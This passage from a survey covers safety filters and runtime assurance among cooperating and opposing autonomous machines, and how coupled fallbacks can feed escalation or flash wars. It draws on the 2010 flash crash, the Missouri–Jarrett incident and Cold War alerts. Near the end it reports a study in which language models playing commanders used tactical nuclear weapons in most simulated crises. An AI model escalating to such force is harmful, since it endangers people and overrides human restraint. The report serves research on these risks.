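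In *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters*, Autenrieb and Spiller (2025) use bids to decide which of two neighbouring vehicles must keep the pair safe. Each vehicle bids how far it would have to depart from its planned command to do so, and the lower bidder takes responsibility. A vehicle that would need more acceleration than it has bids infinity. If neither can keep the pair safe alone, both must act until one can. The two head-on units in the Distributed Simplex example would both have to act, since avoiding the collision takes 6.7 m/s² and each can manage only 5 m/s².

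Their simulations put 3, 8 and 20 vehicles in a square 6 metres wide, and they report that the vehicles stayed apart. They do not say how many runs they did or how many failed, so the evidence is weaker than in the spacecraft study. The design also has a weakness when vehicles can communicate, because each filter then assumes that the neighbour will accelerate away equally hard. A neighbour that has lost the auction is not required to do so, and a winner that relied on it would supply only half the avoidance needed.

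*Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) replaced the auction with one optimisation for the whole group. In a simulation of 100 vehicles, all reached their goals in 7.50 seconds, compared with 22.60 seconds when every vehicle guarded against every neighbour. Much of the extra time came from both vehicles in a pair swerving when one would have been enough. The simulation ignored the acceleration limits that create leaky corners.

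The theorem guarantees that the group stays free of collisions under two demanding assumptions. The responsible vehicle must never underestimate how hard its neighbour may accelerate towards it, and every vehicle must always be able to carry out the duties it receives.

The example of drones A, B and C at 4.2 m/s shows why the second assumption matters. If A and C take the duties, both brake while B hovers, and all three are safe. If B takes both duties, it must accelerate in two directions at once. The optimisation gives these two assignments the same total because it scores each pair separately and adds the scores. A real system would also need to check that no vehicle has been given duties it cannot perform together.

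Other work tries to manage without explicitly assigning responsibility. In *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, Remy, Chang and Leung (2026) trained a model on recorded traffic to estimate how much each driver gives way. The model produces a range of possible splits because people resolve similar situations in different ways. It can help a car predict who will yield, but the drivers have still not agreed on who will. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (2026) describes robots that work out each other's constraints from how they move, so a robot can learn, without any message, of an obstacle that only its partner has detected. The method relies on the partner running a known kind of safety filter.

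### What a shared protocol buys and what it requires

In the lane example, a coordination protocol reduces the crash rate from at least one half to zero. In the spacecraft study, the gain was nine runs in a hundred. A protocol also lets vehicles use safe actions that a cautious uncoordinated rule would forbid, which accounted for most of the time saved by the 100 simulated vehicles. These gains are large only when vehicles are close together.

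Kim and colleagues calculate how long vehicles can safely act without coordinating. They start from the states in which a central controller could keep the group safe. They then remove every state from which some uncoordinated combination of actions could lead out of that set in one step, and repeat this for two steps, three steps and so on. The states that remain after k rounds are those from which the vehicles can safely go k steps without coordinating.

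Suppose the two cars are 200 metres apart, driving towards each other at 20 m/s each, and a lane change takes three seconds. If neither brakes, they close 120 metres during the lane change, so they have the other 80 metres, or two seconds, to settle which car moves. A radio link that takes three seconds to set up would be too slow to help, however reliable it was afterwards.

Vehicles can also use this calculation to send fewer messages. Each computes the same countdown from the same positions and speeds, stays silent until it reaches zero, and then coordinates. Kim and colleagues proved that this keeps the group safe. In one of their examples, two agents each steer one coordinate of a point that must stay inside a circle. Starting from the centre, they could safely act alone for about 0.57 time units, but the computed countdown allowed only 0.29 because the method rounds positions to a grid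 and uses conservative estimates. The grid covers the joint state of all the vehicles, so the calculation quickly becomes too large as the group grows.

The countdown works only if every vehicle has the same model of the others, including their speed, braking and range of actions, and only if a channel is working when the countdown ends. The Überlingen collision shows that everyone must also know which protocol takes precedence when two protocols give different orders. Cooperating operators can arrange this in advance, as airlines and regulators eventually did, but opposing forces usually cannot.

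## When the safety layers of two opponents meet

Opposing forces seldom agree on a protocol, but some safety proofs don't need one. Suppose side A proves that its machine stays safe as long as side B's machine never accelerates harder than a stated limit. If B's machine switches to its fallback controller, its physical capabilities stay the same. A's proof covers every action within the limit, so it also covers B's fallback, its return to normal control and any rapid switching between the two.

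Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, give a precise version of this argument for two competing robots. For each robot they define Ω, the largest set of states in which the robot always has a way to remain in Ω whatever its opponent does. An action a is safe in state s if it keeps the robot in Ω against every possible opposing action b:

A_safe(s) = {a : the next state is in Ω for every b}.

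A robot that starts in Ω and chooses only from this list never leaves Ω. The proof is the same induction as for a single machine, except that each check must also allow for the opponent's action. If A's and B's checks each allow for everything the other's machine can do, and the encounter starts in a state that is recoverable for both, then neither machine ever breaks its safety limit.

This is stronger protection than Distributed Simplex gives, because the set Ω doesn't depend on the opponent following any rule at all.

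### Actions outside the bound

The guarantee holds only if B stays within the limit that A has assumed. In the rover that Phan and colleagues built, one component ensured what another assumed. A has no such control over B, so it must estimate B's limits.

Suppose the two machines close on each other in a straight line at 10 m/s. A can brake at 5 m/s² and assumes that B can accelerate towards it at no more than 3 m/s². In the worst case, the closing speed falls by 2 m/s every second, and A needs 25 metres to bring it to zero. If B can actually accelerate at 4 m/s², the closing speed falls by only 1 m/s every second, and the machines collide at about 7 m/s even though A tripped on time and braked fully.

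Estimating an opponent's limits by watching it is risky, because fallbacks are rare. Records of a thousand patrols by B's aircraft would mostly show what B's pilots or advanced controllers do. They would hardly include a manoeuvre like Auto GCAS's 5g pull-up, although a nearby aircraft would have to allow for it. An estimate based on ordinary behaviour may therefore fail when B's safety layer takes over. A can avoid this problem by using limits based on what B's aircraft could physically do, but this makes A much more cautious.

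Many designs use a more convenient assumption. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a model race car whose Simplex system assumed that every rival would hold its speed and direction for the next second. The rivals had no Simplex system of their own. In simulation, a controller that followed a fixed line round the track crashed in every run in several settings without Simplex, and it never crashed with Simplex. The monitor flagged none of this controller's commands as unsafe on a clear track at 0.5 m/s, but it flagged 79% of them with obstacles, more rivals and a speed of 1.5 m/s.

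Another controller, which steers for the widest gap, did worse with Simplex in one setting. At the lowest speed and with the fewest rivals, it crashed in all five runs with Simplex and in none without it. Its backup controller was not verified, so the usual Simplex guarantee did not apply, and five runs is a small sample. Even so, switching to a "safe" controller can create a hazard in traffic that the plain controller handled.

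### Several opponents at once

If the machines can move only along a line, A can retreat from B unless another hostile machine is behind A. Choi and colleagues describe the leaky corner, which arises even when all the aircraft are trying to keep apart, and opponents may not be trying to do so.

Weng, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric for Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, ran into this problem with ordinary traffic. Their metric takes a snapshot of the road and calculates how soon a car could collide with a neighbour if the neighbour tried as hard as possible to hit it and the car tried as hard as possible to escape. They wanted to assume that every neighbour might be hostile, since only that assumption gives an absolute guarantee. But a car surrounded by others cannot escape if they all try to hit it, so the metric would rate much normal driving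 as unsafe.

As a compromise, the metric assumes that at most one neighbour is uncooperative, and the car has no information about which one. The metric checks each neighbour separately and keeps the worst result. For example, if the car in front brakes hard, the metric assumes that the car behind will brake too.

That assumption is fair on a road, where nearly everyone wants to avoid a crash, but poor in combat, where several hostile machines may belong to the same force and act together. A would have to treat the group as one opponent with all of its combined options, and calculating the safe set becomes unmanageable beyond two or three vehicles. If the mission allows it, A could instead keep far enough away that only one opponent is ever in range.

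### Outcomes that neither proof mentions

A safety proof covers a list of properties, such as avoiding collisions or staying inside an area. Escalation involves both sides, so neither side's engineers would naturally list it.

Suppose A's ships launch decoys whenever a missile might be approaching, and B's ships switch on their targeting radars when unidentified objects appear in the air. A's monitors treat a targeting radar as a sign of attack. A false alarm on one of A's ships could then leave both forces on the verge of firing, even though no ship is damaged and every property proved about the safety layers still holds.

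The most relevant theorem about two protected opponents does not close this gap. Wu and colleagues consider a "perfect" filter, which replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action alone. They prove that if both players use perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game (where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone) is also an equilibrium of the original game when both players are restricted to safe behaviour. If a player had a better safe strategy, the filter would let it through unchanged, so the player could have used it in the filtered game as well. Two players who would restrict themselves to safe behaviour anyway therefore lose nothing by using perfect filters.

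The theorem requires a zero-sum game, in which one player's loss is the other's gain. To make a collision fit, Wu and colleagues need a rule that always blames exactly one robot. In their game, the robot that was closing faster is blamed and loses. Such a rule excludes outcomes that are bad for both sides, and an unintended war may be one. Combat also has no referee. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, contrasts it with stock markets, where regulators can halt trading when prices fall too fast, and writes that war has "no arbiter to call 'time out'".

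### The price of assuming the worst

A can guard against a wrong estimate by assuming that B is very capable and very hostile, but it then has to keep a larger distance. This distance is easiest to calculate on a straight line. If A brakes at rate a while B accelerates towards it at rate u, their closing speed falls at a − u, and they need a distance of Δv²/(2(a − u)) to stop closing, where Δv is the initial closing speed. For a = 5 m/s² and Δv = 10 m/s, the distances for different values of u are as follows.

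| What A assumes B will do | Fall in closing speed (m/s²) | Distance needed (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 10 | 5 |
| Hold its speed | 5 | 10 |
| Accelerate towards A at 2.5 m/s² | 2.5 | 20 |
| Accelerate towards A at 4 m/s² | 1 | 50 |
| Accelerate towards A at 4.5 m/s² | 0.5 | 100 |
| Accelerate towards A at 5 m/s² | 0 | No distance is enough |

In the last row, B can accelerate as hard as A can brake, so their relative braking is zero. A must therefore treat any closing speed as unrecoverable, however small it is and however far away B is.

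Real machines have top speeds, which makes the result less severe. Suppose each machine is moving at 5 m/s towards the other and neither can exceed 20 m/s. In the worst case, B speeds up while A brakes and then retreats. The gap shrinks at a steady 10 m/s for three seconds, until B reaches its top speed. It stops shrinking two seconds later, when A is retreating at the same speed. A needs 40 metres, compared with 5 metres for a cooperating pair. If B's top speed is even slightly higher than A's, no distance is enough, because B will eventually catch up.

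B's engineers can make the same calculation about A. Both machines then trip at 40 metres, where cooperating machines would trip at 5. They also trip more often, because far more of their encounters bring them within 40 metres than within 5. These figures are for an idealised pair, but in general, the more hostile each side assumes the other to be, the more of its time it spends in fallback.

Simulated races give some evidence of how much performance this caution sacrifices. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) compared safety filters for model race cars, with 1,000 simulated races for each. A filter that only avoided danger kept 98.2% of races safe, but its car overtook about once per race and tended to stay stuck behind a slower opponent. A filter designed to get ahead safely and stay there kept 98.0% of races safe, and its car overtook 9.6 times per race and finished two laps in 97 seconds instead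 of 111. A third filter, designed to get ahead but not to stay there, kept only 56.8% of races safe. Some of the lost performance therefore comes from crude filter design, and a better filter can recover it, though it still needs a workable model of what the opponent may do.

### A fallback as a signal

An opponent can often observe a fallback, such as aircraft turning for home, ships scattering or a radar coming on, and its monitor may classify the change as a danger.

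Fallbacks among cooperating machines tend to help each other. When one unit in Distributed Simplex brakes, both members of the pair come closer to returning to normal. Between opponents, a fallback that protects one machine can reduce the safety margin that the other's monitor calculates. The danger depends largely on how each machine's fallback affects the other's margin, which an engineer can't determine by examining either machine alone.

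A simple invented example shows how the two can become stuck in fallback. Machines A and B each check the situation once a second and follow the same rule. Each goes into fallback if it has an alarm of its own or if the other was in fallback a second ago, and otherwise returns to normal. A then has a false alarm that lasts two seconds.

| Second | A's false alarm | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off | Normal | Normal |
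| 1 | On | Fallback | Normal |
| 2 | On | Fallback | Fallback |
| 3 | Off | Fallback, because B was | Fallback, because A was |
| 4 and after | Off | Fallback | Fallback |

Both machines stay in fallback after the alarm ends because each follows a prudent-sounding rule to wait for the other to return to normal first. If the false alarm had lasted only one second, they would have alternated forever, with one in fallback while the other was normal.

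Rare false alarms are enough to produce this. Suppose each side has a 1% chance per day of a false alarm long enough to set off the other. The chance that the pair locks within 30 days is then 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. If the two systems were not linked, each such alarm would have caused only a two-second interruption.

Either side could break the lock by returning to normal and staying there long enough for the other to respond. Until then, it would be unprotected against an opponent still on alert, so each has a reason to let the other go first. The deadlocked robots in the previous section had a similar problem, but their designers could program them all to circle in the same direction.

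### Answering in proportion

Many responses vary in size instead of being on or off. Suppose A answers each of B's actions with one k_A times as large, and B answers each of A's with one k_B times as large. A round trip, in which B answers A and A answers B, then multiplies the size of the action by k_A × k_B, and n round trips multiply it by (k_A × k_B)ⁿ.

| A's factor | B's factor | Product | Size after ten round trips |
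|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.21 | 6.7 |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 87 |

Each side's response can be measured as a ratio to what it observes. If the product of the two ratios is below 1, the exchange dies out, and if it is above 1, the exchange grows, much as a cascade does depending on whether each fallback triggers, on average, fewer or more than one further fallback. Because only the product matters, one restrained side can calm the exchange. For example, if one side responds with 150% of what it observes and the other with 60%, the product is 0.9 and the exchange dies out.

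If each side responds with 1.25 times as many drones as the other has in the air, a mistaken launch of four drones would call for about 350 after ten round trips. If each force has only 100, both would have all of them in the air by the eighth round trip, which takes 80 seconds at five seconds per reply. Escalation like this is one way a flash war could start.

An exchange can escalate even if neither side intends it. If two forces each try to match the other's actions exactly, with a factor of 1, but their sensors overestimate those actions by 25%, the exchange grows as fast as if both had chosen a factor of 1.25 and had accurate sensors. A commander who reviewed either side's rule on paper would find it strictly proportional.

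The arithmetic is exact, but the model is only an illustration. Real forces don't answer every action with a fixed multiple, and they can run out of equipment or stop to think. No experiment has measured these factors for opposing military systems. They are mainly useful for showing that an engineer who tests one side can find k_A but not the product.

### USS Jarrett and USS Missouri

In the Gulf War, one ship's protective measure set off another's automatic defence. On 25 February 1991 the battleship USS Missouri was shelling Iraqi positions, with the frigate USS Jarrett two to three miles away. The Jarrett carried a Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down incoming missiles and can fire without an order.

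According to the US Defense Department's account, GulfLINK's *Friendly-fire Incidents*, the Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of reflective material that confuses a missile's radar, during an attack by an Iraqi Silkworm missile. The decoys seem to have worked. Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm* credits flares and chaff with confusing the missile's guidance before the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot it down. But the Jarrett's gun, which was in automatic mode, fired a short burst at the chaff. The Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the battleship. One went through thin plating and a guest berth, and nobody was hurt.

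The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* puts the accident later the same day, after the Gloucester had left. In this version, another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, warned of a likely missile after smoke appeared from a fire on shore, but no missile was coming. The Missouri launched chaff, which fell between the two American ships, and the Jarrett's gun locked on to it.

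The accounts also differ on why the gun fired. GulfLINK calls it a malfunction, whereas The War Zone's later account describes a gun that was already set to engage automatically and found a target. If the later account is right, a false alarm triggered one ship's defences, which then triggered another's, without any equipment malfunctioning.

The case is only an analogy for opposing safety layers, because chaff and a Phalanx are defences against attack, not verified baseline controllers. The ships were also allies, so the Missouri's crew had every reason to treat the hits as an accident, and no system on board responded to them automatically. If the ships had belonged to opposing navies, the same four rounds would have looked like an attack.

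Scharre mentions a similar accident from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The day after a Patriot air-defence battery shot down an allied Tornado jet, another battery's radar locked on to an American F-16. The F-16's pilot fired on the battery and destroyed the radar, but nobody was killed. The pilot chose to fire, so only one side of the exchange was automated, but the two sides were again friendly forces that shared a command and could sort it out afterwards.

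### Triggering a fallback on purpose

An opponent who can predict when A's machines will trip into fallback can choose when to trip them. Scharre calls exploiting predictable behaviour "behavioral hacking". The machines stop doing their job in fallback, but they may still be safe, so the opponent does not need to break any safety proof. If a whole fleet shares the same fallback rule, a single provocation may stop much of it.

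A predictable safety reaction can put a driverless car at a disadvantage against its rivals. *Competitive Driving of Autonomous Vehicles* (Hartmann, Shiller and Azaria, 2021) describes a controller, entered in a simulated race, that avoided collisions even when the rules made the other car responsible for avoiding them. The controller's car held third place for much of the final. With three laps to go, another team's car entered its safety zone from the right. The controller's car was at the far left of the track with no room to steer away, so it braked in the middle of a turn, spun off and finished sixth. Nothing suggests that the other team caused this deliberately.

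Six copies of the same controller had earlier driven 30 laps together, often within a few dozen metres of each other at around 80 metres per second, without a collision or a loss of control. Each copy left the others the room they needed. A test against one's own software is therefore a weak guide to a race against someone else's, and the same is probably true of military exercises in which both sides fly the same system.

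A force that hides its thresholds makes them harder to exploit, but also makes it more likely that a cautious opponent will cross one by accident. Scharre points out that competitors are unlikely to share their algorithms, which makes unexpected interactions between them more likely. Anyone who deliberately provokes a fallback faces the same uncertainty, and may expect a retreat but instead set off a response like the lock or the growing exchange above.

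### Experiments with opposing safety layers

In the most realistic flight tests of runtime assurance against hostile commands, the commands have come from the aircraft's own pilots. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a system called Guardrails on a modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base. Guardrails continually predicts whether a prepared recovery manoeuvre would still keep the aircraft within its limits, and blends more of that manoeuvre into the pilot's commands as the margin shrinks. Across 14 test scenarios in five flights, pilots deliberately tried to break limits on g-force, altitude and position, and the system kept the aircraft within them every time. No test involved a second aircraft with its own safety layer.

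Driverless racing brings rival software together on real tracks. Five teams raced identical cars at Imola in Italy, and one won because the two leaders crashed into each other, according to EVs & Beyond's *Five cars, no drivers*. We can't tell from the crash alone whether either car's safety software contributed to it.

The closest thing to a controlled experiment is a tournament that Wu and colleagues ran between simulated four-legged robots. Two robots start at opposite ends of a field 5.2 metres long and 3 metres wide, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Nine kinds of controller played each other, with 3,900 games per pairing. Five of the nine used the same safety filter, which Wu and colleagues trained against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail. Many games therefore had a filter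 on each side.

The best controller had trained with the filter in place from the start. It won 76.5% of its games and broke no safety limit in 90% of them. The strongest opponent in the pool beat it by only 11 percentage points, but beat the controllers trained by other methods by 54 to 75 points. The safety violations in the remaining 10% of games reflect the gap between the perfect filter the theorem assumes and the real one, which is a neural network approximation.

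Adding the filter to a controller only after training made the controller safer but not much better at winning. In a second game, where one robot attacks and the other defends, adding it this way cut one controller's win rate from 68% to 46%. Wu and colleagues found that such controllers kept proposing actions that the filter had to block, because they had never learned to work with it. A force that fits a safety layer to an existing autopilot might also do worse against a capable opponent, though a football-like game is weak evidence for that.

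They also tested real robots against a person, with ten trials in attack and ten in defence. The best controller scored in seven attacks and held the person off in seven defences. It broke a safety limit in two attacks and one defence. Another controller broke no safety limits in its ten defences but never stopped the person, because it wandered across the field and avoided any contest.

The tournament didn't test two different safety layers against each other, because every filtered robot carried the same filter. The published safety rates are also averages over filtered and unfiltered opponents. No published experiment appears to have tested opposing runtime assurance systems from separate design teams against each other, or counted how often one side's intervention triggered the other's.

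## Flash wars: do automatic fallbacks slow escalation or feed it?

Strategists worry about what opposing automated forces would do to each other, despite the lack of experiments. In 2016 Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the first American policy on autonomous weapons, compared such forces with stock-trading programs. Trading programs had helped drive American share prices down and back up within half an hour in 2010. Scharre titled one part of his 2018 book *Army of None* "Flash War", and wrote that year in the Foreign Policy article *A Million Mistakes a Second* that "a flash war would be downright disastrous". Other strategists took up the term "flash war".

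### The argument, premise by premise

The argument for taking flash wars seriously has four premises:

1. Both sides field automated systems that respond to each other's actions.
2. The systems respond faster than people can intervene.
3. Nobody can predict the interaction in advance.
4. Nothing outside the two forces will stop it.

The automated systems exist, but on a small scale. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that countries have had automatic air and missile defences since at least the 1980s but have rarely used the automatic modes in combat. He described the many drones over Ukraine as mostly remote-controlled and barely cooperating with each other. He thought it might take several decades for fighting to become too fast for people to keep up.

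Competition could push both sides to act faster than humans can decide. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argue that a system that waits for a human order loses to one that does not. A person needs minutes to think a situation through, while two swarms close together would have to react within a split second. They quote Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2016 that the United States did not want to delegate lethal decisions to machines but might have to reconsider if a rival did.

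The interaction is hard to predict because neither side can rehearse against the other's real software. Altmann and Sauer give a harmless civilian example from 2011, when two booksellers' pricing programs drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million on Amazon. The biologist Michael Eisen, who tracked the listings, worked out that one program charged 0.9983 times the other's price, while the other charged about 1.27 times the first's. Each round therefore raised the price by about 27%, the kind of growth the previous section calculated for answering in proportion.

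These premises don't quite show that a war would follow, because an unpredictable exchange may die down as easily as it grows. Altmann and Sauer claim only that escalation could result. The argument also has to assume that the responses intensify each other.

Automatic fallbacks might stop a flash war, contrary to the claim that nothing will, because each side has its own safety layer and that layer could make its machines stop shooting. Nobody has documented a flash war, or a fight that began because many machines fell back together. The link between correlated fallbacks and flash wars is therefore an inference, based mainly on the 2010 stock market flash crash.

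### Two kinds of pause on 6 May 2010

Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), released the official study of the crash that September. It is the second of three documents in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Gregg Berman, an SEC adviser who worked on the study, described its evidence in a speech two weeks later.

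At 2:32 p.m. a large investor began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and traded them back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster. It finished the order in about 20 minutes instead of the hours it would normally have taken.

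Meanwhile the buyers were disappearing. Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, gave the number of E-Mini contracts for which somebody had a standing offer to buy:

| Time | Contracts that buyers were offering to take |
|---|---|
| Morning | About 100,000 |
| Mid-afternoon | Under 50,000 |
| 2:40 p.m. | About 15,000 |
| About 2:45 p.m. | About 1,000 |

The E-Mini price fell by about 5% in five minutes. At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted E-Mini trading for five seconds. Much like a Simplex decision module, the safeguard looks ahead. It stops the market when a chain of automatic sell orders, each triggered by the falling price, would otherwise push the price too far in one jump. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the halt, according to CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange. When trading resumed the price steadied,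 and within about ten minutes it had recovered.

Shares had their worst moments after the futures had begun to recover. Firms that usually stand ready to buy and sell told SEC staff that prices were moving too fast and that they had hit their limits on risk, losses or positions. They could not tell whether the prices were real or a data error, and they did not want to continue in either case. Some cut back and others stopped trading altogether.

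In runtime assurance terms, many monitors had tripped on the same stimulus. Each pause made sense for the firm that made it but left fewer buyers for everyone else, so prices moved faster and the remaining firms had more reason to stop. Sell orders kept arriving. For some, the only offers left were "stub quotes", placeholders as low as a penny that nobody expected to use, and hundreds of shares and funds traded at absurd prices. Procter & Gamble was down 23%, then 36% a minute later. Berman was amazed that nobody in the whole market put up about $25 million to buy it when it was down 23%.

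Berman attributed the damage to sellers who were still active while the buyers were in fallback. The firms' private pauses shared a cause, but they started and ended at different times and worked in different ways. He compared the market with a stadium, where everyone can see if all stand or all sit, but not if half stand and half sit.

The exchange's pause applied to both buyers and sellers. It stopped trades for a fixed time but let traders keep revising their offers, whereas the firms' private pauses removed offers while trading continued. The exchange's pause was automatic and no regulator ordered it, although Altmann and Sauer credit the rescue to circuit breakers established by monitoring authorities. It could work because every E-Mini trade passed through that one exchange. Shares were traded on many exchanges, and there was no common pause for a single falling share until the SEC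 approved a trial of one later that year.

It is uncertain how much credit the five-second halt deserves. CME Group has an interest in praising its own safeguard, and buyers might have returned anyway once the price was low enough. Official advisers judged that the halt had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short if real news was driving prices down, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. A pause can end a fall that comes from a misunderstanding, but it only delays one that has a real cause, as March 2020 showed. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) examined the four market-wide halts that month, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. On 16 March the S&P 500 triggered the halt at a 7% loss and still closed about 12% down.

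The causes of the crash are also in dispute. *The Flash Crash*, a paper by a CFTC economist and his co-authors, found that high-frequency traders did not cause it. Berman agreed, but added that the traders' programs followed prices down and then traded much less after 2:45. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a trader in London with manipulating the market that day, and a CFTC official held him partly responsible for the imbalance between buyers and sellers. If the official was right, part of what triggered everyone's fallbacks was deliberate.

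### What a fleet-wide fallback does to the opponent

A battle calms down when the shooters stop, unlike share prices, which crashed when buyers stopped trading. But a military fallback can also provoke the other side, depending on what the machines do and how they interpret it. Most fallbacks are one of four kinds: the machines hold their fire, withdraw, hand control to a person, or fire in self-defence.

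Suppose B is deciding whether to strike A first. If B strikes, it loses F to whatever A can still do in return. If B waits and A attacks, B loses W. B puts the probability of such an attack at p, so waiting costs it pW on average. Striking first is the cheaper choice when

p > F/W.

The left side represents B's fear and the right side its opportunity, where a low value means a good opportunity. The economist Thomas Schelling described the same logic in 1960 as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. The following numbers are invented, with W fixed at 80.

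| A's fallback | B's fear, p | B's loss if it strikes, F | Striking first pays above | Cheaper choice for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 40 | 50% | Wait |
| Hold fire, and B recognises it | 5% | 10 | 12.5% | Wait |
| Hold fire, and B is unsure what it is | 20% | 10 | 12.5% | Strike |
| Withdraw out of reach | 10% | 60 | 75% | Wait |
| Defensive fire | 60% | 40 | 50% | Strike |

The model leaves out the political damage a state would suffer from starting a war that might otherwise never have happened. That damage raises the threshold for attacking and is one reason states pass up most such openings.

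When side A's machines hold their fire, they become less frightening to side B but easier to destroy. B gains almost nothing if one drone in a hundred does this, but if all hundred do it, B has an opening that may close in minutes and must guess whether it is looking at a safety stop, a fault or a trick. The fallback calms B only if B's fear drops enough to outweigh the opportunity to attack.

Leaving a fallback needs as much care as entering it. After a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado in Iraq in 2003, commanders kept the batteries on standby as a precaution. On 2 April, one battery's radar showed an incoming missile that did not exist, probably because of interference from other radars. The operator switched the battery from standby to ready. It was still in automatic mode, so it fired at once, and the missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Scharre suggests that the operator either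 did not know the mode or forgot it under pressure. If a whole fleet ended a hold-fire at the same moment, the opponent would see all its weapons become ready to fire together.

Withdrawal looks like the safest kind of fallback because the machines survive and B has less to gain from a first strike, but it leaves whatever they were guarding undefended. B may be more interested in an open strait than in the drones that patrolled it. Some protective movements also resemble preparations for an attack. Submarines that leave port and bombers that scatter to distant airfields are harder to destroy, but a force about to start a war would move them the same way.

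Handing control to a person works as a hold-fire until the person answers. For one machine this may take seconds. When hundreds ask at once, their requests form a queue, as Waymo's did in San Francisco, and the opening for an opponent lasts until the queue clears. Army investigators blamed the Tornado's loss partly on a culture of "trusting the system without question", and operators facing a hundred requests at once would have little time to judge each one well.

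Defensive fire is the only fallback that adds shooting. Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms close together in a crisis, each set to evade or counter-attack at the first sign of an attack. A glint of sunlight that resembles a rocket flame, a sudden move or a malfunction could start the fighting. Shooting down an incoming drone kills nobody, but some existing automatic systems also aim at the source of incoming fire, where there may be people. If a whole fleet responds at once, the effect of either response is multiplied, and the other side may struggle to tell several hundred interceptors launched in one second from an attack.

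### Coupled alerts in the Cold War

The superpowers faced a slower version of this problem for decades. Paul Bracken argued in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983) that the American and Soviet warning systems had become coupled. Each side watched the other so closely that it would soon detect an alert and take protective steps, which the first side would detect in turn. He compared this with the mobilisations of 1914. An alert resembles a Simplex fallback in that it is a protective change of state that an opponent can see.

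The best-known test of whether alerts feed each other came on the night of 24 October 1973, during the Arab–Israeli war. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, warned that he might send troops to the Middle East alone, and American intelligence had detected Soviet airborne divisions on alert. US officials put their forces worldwide on DEFCON 3, the middle of five alert levels. The Soviet alert had helped to cause the American one, but the cycle stopped there because Soviet leaders discussed the American alert and decided not to answer it with one of their own. The crisis eased within days.

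Scott Sagan studied that alert and two earlier ones in *Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management* (1985) and found that an alert could make small mistakes more dangerous. During DEFCON 3, mechanics at a Michigan air base accidentally set off the alarm, and B-52 crews ran to their bombers and started the engines before the duty officer called them back.

A similar loop began in November 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of some air units in eastern Europe during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence general in Germany, learned of the change but recommended against raising NATO's alert in response. A US government review later concluded that he had acted on instinct and been lucky. Some historians doubt that the Soviet leadership was as alarmed as the review supposed. An automatic rule that matched the other side's readiness would have raised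 the alert either way.

People stopped the false alarms too. In the best-known case, in September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a warning of five incoming American missiles, partly because an attack with only five made no sense. Altmann and Sauer point out that such checks were possible because missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. The Cold War record supports the claim that protective measures can trigger each other, and it also shows how often a person stopped the escalation, but it can't show what would have happened if nobody had had time to do so.

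### What the wargames found

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, describes the wargame closest to the flash-war scenario. Human players commanded forces that included crewed and autonomous systems, and they could choose how much autonomy to give the machines. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended.

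The players also changed the autonomy settings to signal resolve, much as the United States moved to DEFCON 3 in 1973. That alert left the decision to fire with people, but a higher autonomy setting passes some of it to the machine, so a player who only wants to look determined also makes an accident more likely. Wong and colleagues thought machines would probably be worse than people at reading signals, especially signals of de-escalation.

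RAND called the study exploratory, and a single game can show that something is possible but not how likely it is. The players were human and had time to talk between moves. The game did not isolate the effect of fallbacks or compare one safety rule with another.

RAND's other wargame of that year is sometimes mentioned alongside it but addressed a different question. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game to compare remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles in a fight between two companies of troops. It measured how well the vehicles fought in a war that had already begun.

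More recent games have used language models as commanders. In a study published in 2026 by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, three leading models played each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. This is troubling evidence about the models' judgement, but the games did not test speed, because they proceeded in turns and the models could reason at length before each move. The models also had no verified fallback.

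### The sceptics' case

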